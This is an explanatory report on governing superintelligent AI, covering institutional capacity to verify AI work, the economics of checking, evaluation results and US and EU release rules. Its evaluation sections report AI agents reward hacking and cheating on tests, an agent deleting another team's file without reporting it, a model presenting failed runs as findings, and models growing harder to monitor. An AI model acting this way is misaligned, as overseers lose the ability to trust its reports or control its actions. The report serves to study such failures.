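# Governing superintelligent AI in markets and public institutions

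## What superintelligence means for those who must govern it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. No public AI system meets this definition as of December 2026, though several companies are working towards one and some forecasters expect it within a few years. Such systems would work in banks, hospitals, courts, tax offices and markets. The bodies that govern these places would have to decide what the systems may do, find out what they did, and act when something went wrong, though most of these bodies work only as fast as people can process paperwork.

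Researchers call the study of these problems advanced AI governance. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the literature, defines the field broadly to include norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions. It also lists a dozen names for the technology, including "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). AGI usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, whereas superintelligence is well beyond that level.

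### The systems and the people who answer for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, the term covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, spending money or dealing with others. A model acts as an agent when someone gives it an inbox and a payment account and tells it to settle the week's complaints, but not when it only drafts a refund letter on request.

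The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product, firm or agency. When a hospital buys a diagnostic assistant that runs on another company's model, the hospital is the deployer. The hospital may know very little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may know nothing about the patients, so a regulator who wants full information has to ask both.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own company, before or without public release. Customers and most officials first see a model when it goes on sale. By then the developer may have used it for months on its own code and research.

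### Measuring a system against its institutions

Superintelligence is ordinarily defined by comparing AI with people, but Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, compares it with institutions. Perrier asks when markets and redistribution can still deliver a chosen efficient outcome once very capable AI takes part in the economy. Answering this requires a test of when an economy counts as superintelligent.

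The test starts from a class of tasks, D, of the kind that institutions have to perform: verifying, responding, enforcing. For a system i, κ_i(D) stands for its verified capability on those tasks within the time the institutions have to respond. κ_I(D) stands for the institutions' own capacity to verify and respond. Someone fixes a margin λ, greater than 1, beforehand. The system substantially exceeds its institutions if there is some D for which

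κ_i(D) > λ · κ_I(D)

An economy is superintelligent in Perrier's sense if even one AI system meets this condition on one class of tasks. The condition includes a margin because institutions are often slightly behind the people they supervise, and without it many ordinary situations would meet the test. Fixing the margin in advance prevents anyone from changing the threshold after seeing the result.

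Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency can properly review 200 filings a week and a company's AI system starts to produce 1,000. The agency has set λ at 2, so the system exceeds the agency once it produces more than 400 filings a week. If the law gives the agency four weeks to object before a filing takes effect, then in four weeks 4,000 filings arrive, the agency reads 800, and 3,200 take effect unread. Doubling the staff raises the threshold to 800, which is still too low. At 500 reviews a week the system no longer exceeds the agency by this measure, but half of the filings still go unread, because a λ of 2 allows twice as many filings as the agency can review. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much unchecked activity a society will accept.

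If the law instead forbids anything to take effect without review, the backlog grows by 800 filings a week and reaches 10,400 after thirteen weeks, a full year of the agency's work. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case in which consultants with AI submit 2,000 assessments a year that all appear similar in quality. The capacity to check them does not grow, so development stalls even though no regulator opposed it.

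Counting filings is simple but ignores quality. One filing a week that nobody at the agency can understand would defeat the agency as thoroughly as too many filings would. Perrier also requires the institution to distinguish the outcome it wanted from conduct that merely looks the same in its data, which is harder than handling volume. The paper gives no method for measuring either side of the inequality, so a real agency would have to choose a unit, such as filings, hours or errors caught. The left-hand side also counts only verified capability, so it will understate the capability of a system that nobody has tested properly or that conceals what it can do.

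Even so, this definition suits governance better than a comparison with one human. Bank supervisors do not need to be cleverer than the traders they supervise. They rely on records, deadlines, specialists and the threat of penalties, and the whole system of supervision has to keep up. The definition also includes time. Perrier argues that a sufficiently capable system could plan, negotiate and commit itself over horizons that institutional response cycles cannot track, so rules that apply only after harm occurs would always lag. A government can also change the quantities involved by hiring reviewers, buying them better tools, lengthening the window or capping the number of filings. If the measure were the gap between a machine and the cleverest person alive, the government could adjust nothing short of stopping the machine.

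A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. Each filing by the system in the example could be worse than a competent clerk's. An example of the opposite case comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found together with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000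 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

A mathematician and an AI system produced a proof that no person could read in full, but the checkers processed it in a day. The institutions of mathematics have ample capacity if D is "confirm that the proof is valid", but almost none if D is "explain why the theorem is true". A system can pass the test in one field and fail it in another, or pass and fail it within the same field, because the result depends as much on how hard the work is to check as on how hard it is to do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) bases an economic argument on the cost of checking.

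### Where AI stands in December 2026

Software shows the same split, and there are figures for it. Models are usually measured by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the evaluation group METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times human experts on the same work, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, which is a small sample for judging agents that can work through much longer jobs.

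Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on easily verified software tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, where its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is two to three times shorter than on METR's. Together, these estimates imply that the same agents can handle tasks perhaps 40 to 60 times longer when the work is easy to verify than when it is a company's everyday work. This should give regulators only limited comfort. AI is strongest where outsiders can catch its mistakes, but a computer can't confirm line by line whether a loan decision was fair or a drug application sound. Both the systems and the people checking them are weaker on such questions, so it is unclear whether the checkers could catch the systems' mistakes.

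The fastest publicly visible progress has been in mathematics. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

AI seems much further from mastering open-ended work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested later, including the newest from both companies, met the employee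 standard. The tasks come from one organisation, but they are closer to an office job than most benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade.

The leading models also differ from one another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this uneven ability "jagged". He writes that the models often perform at expert level but remain well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these failures are no longer simple errors that a reader would spot. That makes them harder for an agency to catch.

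Forecasts range from next year to the middle of the 2030s, partly because they concern different events. The nearest come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably reach the point during 2027 where it would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. These AIs would be deployed internally, so outsiders might not see this happen. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and his co-authors published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. Their forecast also moved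 a long way because of one report, so another could move it back. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer.

Others give longer timelines. Hong and her co-authors report that their colleague Anson Ho tried AI on his own job and it failed every task, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within ten years.

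### What Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask of policy

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that superintelligent AI will arrive, which remains in dispute, and work out what policy should then aim at. They ask in which direction superintelligence should shift each set of values, rather than defending one set, because people want different things from government. They call this approach a vector field. For example, someone who gives economic equality a weight of X today should give it a weight of f_Y(X) under the special circumstances Y that superintelligence brings. The function f might add the same amount to every starting point, or it might change which kinds of inequality matter. The method works only if f shows some pattern across ideologies, and they argue that it often does. They group the resulting demands under efficiency, allocation, population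 and process.

Efficiency concerns the size of the gains and the danger of losing them. Policy should lead to safe superintelligence and spread its benefits soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them. It should make safety techniques cheap enough that developers use them, and limit the turbulence that follows when governments rush laws through or let them fall behind. The paper's most drastic demand also falls under efficiency. If a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe, somebody must be able to stabilise the world in time, perhaps through a single highest authority, intensive surveillance or the suppression of dangerous knowledge.

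On allocation, Bostrom and colleagues argue that even a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the danger, so fairness requires that she receive a share of the gains. Great wealth would also make generosity easier. They imagine an economy in which 5% of world output is enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year, which would require 50 to 75 times the output of 2017. At that level, it matters more that the rich give something than whether they give 1% or 10%. They also call for continuity, with no needless concentration of wealth and power and no needless change in who holds them.

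Population policy covers digital minds because some of them may matter morally. It should prevent their mistreatment and coordinate the creation of new ones. Democracy is one reason for coordination. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, a state would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

To govern superintelligent AI, decision-makers need wisdom, technical understanding, a readiness to revise old principles, and the ability either to act fast or to slow AI down to the speed of their deliberations. Consent, for example, makes many transactions lawful, but it would lose its meaning if an AI could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. They also observe that international norms and institutions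 typically take years or decades to design and put in place. They cited surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, but the shortest forecasts now put it about a year away.

These demands conflict with each other. Fast progress is hard to reconcile with caution, as is the power to change a constitution quickly with continuity. A body strong enough to stabilise the world would itself be a concentration of power. The paper does not rank the demands. Governments also cannot count on a well-behaved superintelligence to settle the conflicts because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, some of the decisions will come before such help is available.

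### What any regulator needs

Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later work. To carry out any such proposal, an official needs information, a rule, a decision and a means of enforcement. The agency with 1,000 filings a week has to know what the system submitted and on whose behalf. It needs a rule that separates acceptable filings from unacceptable ones. Someone with authority has to apply that rule to the case before the four weeks run out, and the agency must then be able to enforce the decision by refusing the filing, fining the deployer or cutting the system off.

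Reviewing filings, deciding disputes and enforcing decisions each require their own capacity, and adding capacity for one does little for the others. Screening software might let an agency read all 1,000 filings it receives, while its hearing officers can still decide only 50 disputed ones. Enforcement can fail even when the earlier steps have worked. If a developer has published a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, the agency can bar one company from using the system, but it cannot recall the copies.

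## The cost of checking what AI systems do

For an agency that can read 200 filings a week, the cost of review is as much a problem as the law. Computing power keeps making filings cheaper to produce, but it does far less to lower the cost of an experienced reader's time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, builds its model on this difference. It concludes that once AI agents do much of the work, the economy will run short of verification rather than intelligence. Verification means checking that an output is correct and is what somebody wanted. If the economists are right, the institutions' side of Perrier's inequality will grow slowly however much a government spends on computers.

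### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu place all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, with the easiest to automate first, and give each task i two costs. The first is the cost of automating it:

c_A(i) = i / K

K stands for computing power combined with the reusable knowledge that AI systems draw on. A firm automates task i when the cost of doing so, c_A(i), is below w, the wage it would pay a person to do it. If K doubles, every task costs half as much to automate, and the share of tasks worth automating doubles, up to a maximum of all tasks.

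The second is the cost of verifying the result:

c_H(i) = w · t(i) / S

Here t(i) is the feedback time, or how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment can take years to prove good or bad. The cost is divided by S, the stock of human experience, because an expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. People can afford to verify a task if c_H(i) is below B, the most that anyone will pay to have it checked.

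Computing power appears only in the first formula, so the gap between the two costs widens as computing power grows. If experience falls by a fifth, the cost of a check rises from $40 to $50, and faster chips don't lower it.

The second formula assigns a high cost to work whose errors can go undetected for a long time. Catalini and colleagues count that whole period as part of the cost because somebody remains answerable for any error throughout. This is reasonable for a fund manager who has to hold an investment for ten years. But the formula probably overstates the costs of a bank with thousands of loans, which can check some of them and hold reserves against the rest.

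Comparing c_A with w and c_H with B sorts all work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it more cheaply | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| People do it more cheaply | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, and a loss of human experience moves them from left to right. Both changes add tasks to the runaway risk zone, where work is profitable to automate but too expensive to check. The paper's examples include a codebase that passes every functional test but contains a serious hidden vulnerability, and an AI-run hedge fund that reports steady returns while it builds up the risk of a rare, enormous loss.

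Catalini and colleagues summarise the divergence with the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to check. This number can mislead. Suppose that out of ten tasks, AI does five more cheaply than people and people can afford to check five, but only two tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet three of the five automated tasks go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from the unchecked tasks, but they still use the gap in their later equations because they expect it to grow along with the number of unchecked tasks. A regulator would do better to count the automated tasks that people cannot afford to check.

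### The check that a firm skips

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of getting a transaction wrong. An error costs the firm $2,000 and costs society, including the firm, $100,000. A human check costs $40 and, for simplicity, always catches the error. Without the check, the firm's expected loss is 0.001 × $2,000 = $2, so it skips the check. But society's expected loss is 0.001 × $100,000 = $100, so the check would be worth its cost to society.

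Over a million transactions, the firm saves $40 million by not checking and loses $2 million to about a thousand errors, while everyone else loses $98 million. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is careless or dishonest. The firm would start checking only if a check cost less than $2 or if its own share of each loss rose above $40,000. Liability rules are meant to raise that share. For society, a $40 check is worthwhile even if it catches only half of the errors, because it would still prevent an average of $50 in losses per transaction.

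Checking a random sample costs less, but it only estimates the error rate. If about 3,000 randomly chosen transactions contain no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Those checks cost $120,000. Nearly all of the individual errors remain, however, and a new version of the system needs a new sample.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call theirs the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad output looks like good output until the feedback time has passed. They calculate its size as

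X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work that AI agents do, s is the share of that work that people can verify, and τ is alignment, the degree to which the agents pursue what people intended. If agents do 1,000 jobs, people can verify 60% of them and τ is 0.8, then X is 0.2 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 80 jobs' worth of work that uses up resources without serving its purpose. The formula spreads misaligned work evenly over checked and unchecked jobs. If it gathers where nobody looks, 80 is too low.

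### How oversight could wear away

Experience has to come from somewhere, and the three economists think that automation cuts off the supply. In the simpler version of their model, the stock of experience changes according to

dS/dt = T_m + T_p − dS

T_m is the time people spend on work that AI could learn to do, T_p is the time they spend on deliberate practice, such as simulations, and the d on the right is the rate at which experience fades. The stock of experience settles at (T_m + T_p)/d. If people spend half their time on such work and none on practice, and experience fades by 10% a year, the stock settles at 5. If AI then does half of that work, the stock falls towards 2.5 and every check eventually costs twice as much.

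The fall is slow. At 10% a year, it takes about seven years to get halfway. A law firm that stopped hiring trainees today would notice little change in its senior reviewers for some time, and once it did, it would need years to train replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop.

Their second mechanism, the codifier's curse, affects the experts who remain. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the corrections become training data, and the next system needs fewer of them. A lawyer who refuses to supply corrections gains little, because a competitor will take the fee. Scarcity also lets the remaining experts charge more. If an expert works twice as fast as a novice but costs three times as much an hour, the expert's check costs 50% more than the novice's.

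Alignment erodes too in the model. People's checking pushes τ up and the measurability gap pulls it down, so that τ settles at

τ = T_v / (T_v + ηG)

where T_v is the time people spend on steering and verification, G is the gap when it is positive, and η is how quickly unchecked systems drift. With a gap of 0.4 and η set at 1, raising T_v from 0.1 to 0.5 raises alignment from 0.20 to about 0.56. If people stop checking altogether, alignment decays towards zero.

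Very little of this rests on measurement. The authors prove that if automation reduces hands-on work and nobody adds practice, experience falls and verification costs rise. They assume that automation reduces hands-on work. They don't estimate η, so the figures for alignment show only the direction of the effect. They also treat the codifier's curse as an extension rather than including it in the core equations.

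The paper understates the importance of its assumption that time spent verifying adds nothing to experience. In practice, a junior doctor who reviews a hundred AI diagnoses surely learns something, especially if someone later reveals which ones were wrong. How serious the missing junior loop is depends on how much people learn from checking compared with doing.

The measured evidence that Catalini and colleagues cite is about jobs and training. Brynjolfsson and co-authors found in 2025 that employment had fallen by 16%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment fell mainly where AI mostly replaced people's work, and held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted them. Beane found in 2019 that robotic surgery had pushed trainee surgeons into "shadow learning" to acquire the skills they needed. These findings fit the theory, but neither shows that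 a profession has become worse at checking.

In the model, practice on simulators can replace some of the lost experience, and better records of what an agent did can shorten the feedback time. But according to the paper, simulators can only bring people up to the frontier of what is known, because AI can learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly.

### What evaluators have found

Epoch AI tests AI models on its own work, which shows what checking involves when a computer cannot grade the answer. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On average, the leading models' output met 65% of the items on a list of what Epoch expects from an employee. Hong and colleagues treat this as failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it.

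One of the failures would have been easy to miss for anyone who read only the write-up. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failed runs as a key finding about what the models could do. To find the mistake, a reviewer had to look at the settings and know how such experiments go wrong. S stands for this kind of experience.

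Hong describes the November round, which Epoch's staff again graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. A company that used the index to choose between them would have missed a large difference in how much correction their work needs. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

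A checker has to catch cheating as well as honest mistakes. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, or oversteps a limit it should respect, instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, which a check of free space alone would have counted as a success.

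GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download, were also among the worst, as the Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

With 25 scenarios, always cheating in one more of them raises a model's cheating rate by four percentage points. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the difference between 4.1% and 62.8%. Buyers can greatly reduce cheating by choosing a different model, but they need published tests to do so. Even the lowest rate is high for unattended work. If the test scenarios were typical of the jobs, an agent with a 0.8% rate would cheat in about 80 of every 10,000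 jobs.

Cheating also damages the tests that governments rely on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. A model that completes a hard task by exploiting the test environment may lack the ability it appears to have, so evaluators have to check how a model passed as well as whether it did. This makes every test more expensive for public bodies that compete with AI companies for the same few experts.

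In October 2026, METR carried out a broader check when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

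A reassurance based on an AI system's limited ability stops holding as that ability grows, and METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and after seeing them it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public version would have overestimated that monitoring.

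The UK AI Security Institute found in December that frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, as they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Written reasoning gives reviewers an easy way to see what an agent is trying to do before its actions have any effect, and the institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. In the model's terms, the cost of verification is rising because this evidence is disappearing, even if reviewers are as experienced as before.

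### When AI checks AI

If there are too few human checkers, AI could do the checking. In the model, the cost of a check is then the cost of human labor or of computation, whichever is lower. The cost of computation falls as computing power grows, so in theory the gap closes.

Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to check AI would create false confidence, because a checker trained on much the same material as the worker will accept the same plausible mistakes. They represent this by multiplying η, the speed of drift, by a penalty whenever AI does the checking, and they assume that the penalty is much larger than 1. Their conclusion depends on that assumption, since the same equations would favour AI checkers if the penalty were 1.

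In the earlier example, a million transactions contain a thousand errors. An AI checker that misses 5% of errors at random leaves 50 of them, and a second, independent checker leaves two or three. If 40% of the errors fall in a blind spot that all the checkers share with the system they are checking, and each checker still misses 5% of the rest, the first checker leaves 430 errors and the second leaves about 402. Adding more checkers never brings the number below 400.

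One AI checker still cuts the total loss from $100 to $43 a transaction. If it costs 50 cents, the firm will buy it too, because it reduces the firm's own expected loss by $1.14. But the remaining $43 loss is more than the $40 price of a human check, so society would still want the human check as well, and the firm now has even less reason to pay for one. If the shared blind spot covered 30% of the errors instead, the remaining loss would be $33.50 and the human check would no longer be worth its price. The whole dispute depends on how often the worker and the checker make the same mistake, which Catalini and colleagues do not measure.

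The evidence on AI graders somewhat supports their pessimism. The research organisation RAND compared five ways of having language models grade work against a rubric, because expert grading is too slow and costly to use at scale. It describes existing AI judges as biased, fragile and out of line with experts' judgements, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a checker with this bias would approve its own output even when that output needed closer review.

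Having people check the cases an automated tool flags removes false alarms but does not find the cases the tool missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used an automated tool to search records of agents' work for cheating, and human reviewers confirmed every case it reported. NIST warns that the tool may still have missed cases, and finding them would mean reading the records it had passed as clean.

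A checker can also fail because the system it oversees is more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest between a weaker AI overseer and a stronger AI system. They had models of different strengths play four games: a debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They then estimated how performance in each game depends on general ability, expressed as an Elo rating, the scale used for chess players. A side with a 400-point lead on that scale should win about ten games in eleven.

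They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one and that model, if it passes, checks the next. Across a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the war game. The rates fell further as the gap widened. These are projections from games, not the odds of controlling a real superintelligence. The differences between the games may be more useful. Oversight succeeded about five times as often in debate as in the code game, so the way an institution sets up a check can matter as much as the ability of whoever carries it out.

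The supposed bottleneck is partly a matter of definition. Once a machine can reliably perform a check, such as running a test on a piece of code, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check as ordinary execution. They count only the remaining checks as human verification, so in their framework AI can never take it over completely. It does not follow that the remaining checks are enough to hold back an economy.

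### What a proof checker can settle

Computer-checked proofs avoid the problems of checkers that share an AI's errors or can't follow its reasoning. The checking program applies fixed rules to each step, so it shares no training data with the AI that wrote the proof. It also doesn't need to understand the argument, which is how, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, a program could confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. A very weak checker can verify the work of a very strong prover if someone can state exactly what the prover has to show.

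That condition is easier to meet in mathematics than in banking. A program can confirm that every approved borrower earned more than a set amount, but choosing the amount and deciding whether it treats borrowers fairly are different tasks. Software falls in between. Programmers can state precisely that a sorting routine must return its items in order, but they would struggle to state everything a hospital needs from its records system.

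Even in mathematics, people still have to judge things that a computer cannot check. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The computer could confirm that the conclusion followed from the definitions it was given, but not that those definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind. A flawless proof of a slightly different statement would also have passed. Five outside experts reviewed the result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests, which proof checkers do not test for.

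## Testing and approval before release

Checking everything that AI systems do may cost more than anyone will pay, so many proposals concentrate the effort on one moment, just before the public can use a new model. Aviation and medicines regulators already work this way. A complete release gate for frontier models would have seven steps:

1. A rule sets a capability threshold, the level of ability or training compute (computing power) at which extra duties begin.
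2. Evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities.
3. They test whether its safeguards work.
4. Somebody decides whether the developer may release it.
5. The developer releases it in stages, starting with a few trusted users.
6. Evaluators test later versions.
7. Somebody withdraws the model if it proves dangerous.

Most of the leading developers are in the United States, which has rules for some of these steps and competing proposals for the others.

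### Rules in force and rules in draft

The federal review is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may have to wait longer, because these partners get access first. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

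Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They still had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about its contents only from people who attended the briefings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a "national-security risk". One of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined either term.

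On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control they agreed to: the developer's own controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. If the auditor finds a fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but nobody outside the company can stop it from releasing the model.

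The accord is one page long and adds no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, now in force, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and to give the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers also face fines if they break the commitments in their own published safety frameworks. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, classes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. A developer can comply with a transparency law and still release a model after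 publishing a worrying test result.

The European Union has binding duties for AI developers and a regulator that can enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't require every developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

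Congress has several bills in draft. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian control. She told reporters that oversight should sit where people can see and question it, rather than inside the national security apparatus. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. As of September 14, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

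### Which models have to stop

Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. A hacking benchmark would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon.

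Other rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. SB 53 sets this threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Anthropic called this an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

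Compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes slightly more than 10^26 operations to train today and better methods halve that amount every year. A new model with that ability would fall below California's threshold within a year and below Anthropic's in a little over three years. Lowering the threshold every year would keep such models covered, but it would also cover more and more harmless ones.

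The financial test protects start-ups from the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. This becomes more likely if the compute needed falls, as Anthropic concedes it may. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, and it wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. With a capability threshold, somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the testing requirement applies to it. The practical answer is probably a short screening test for every large model, followed by a full evaluation of those that do well on it.

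### Testing the model and its safeguards

A May draft of the executive order gave the federal government up to 90 days for its review, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed allows 30 days. Nolan reports that officials from several agencies will run the reviews and that they asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. This gives them a realistic product to test, but they will find any problems when the developer has already announced a release date and has the least time to fix them.

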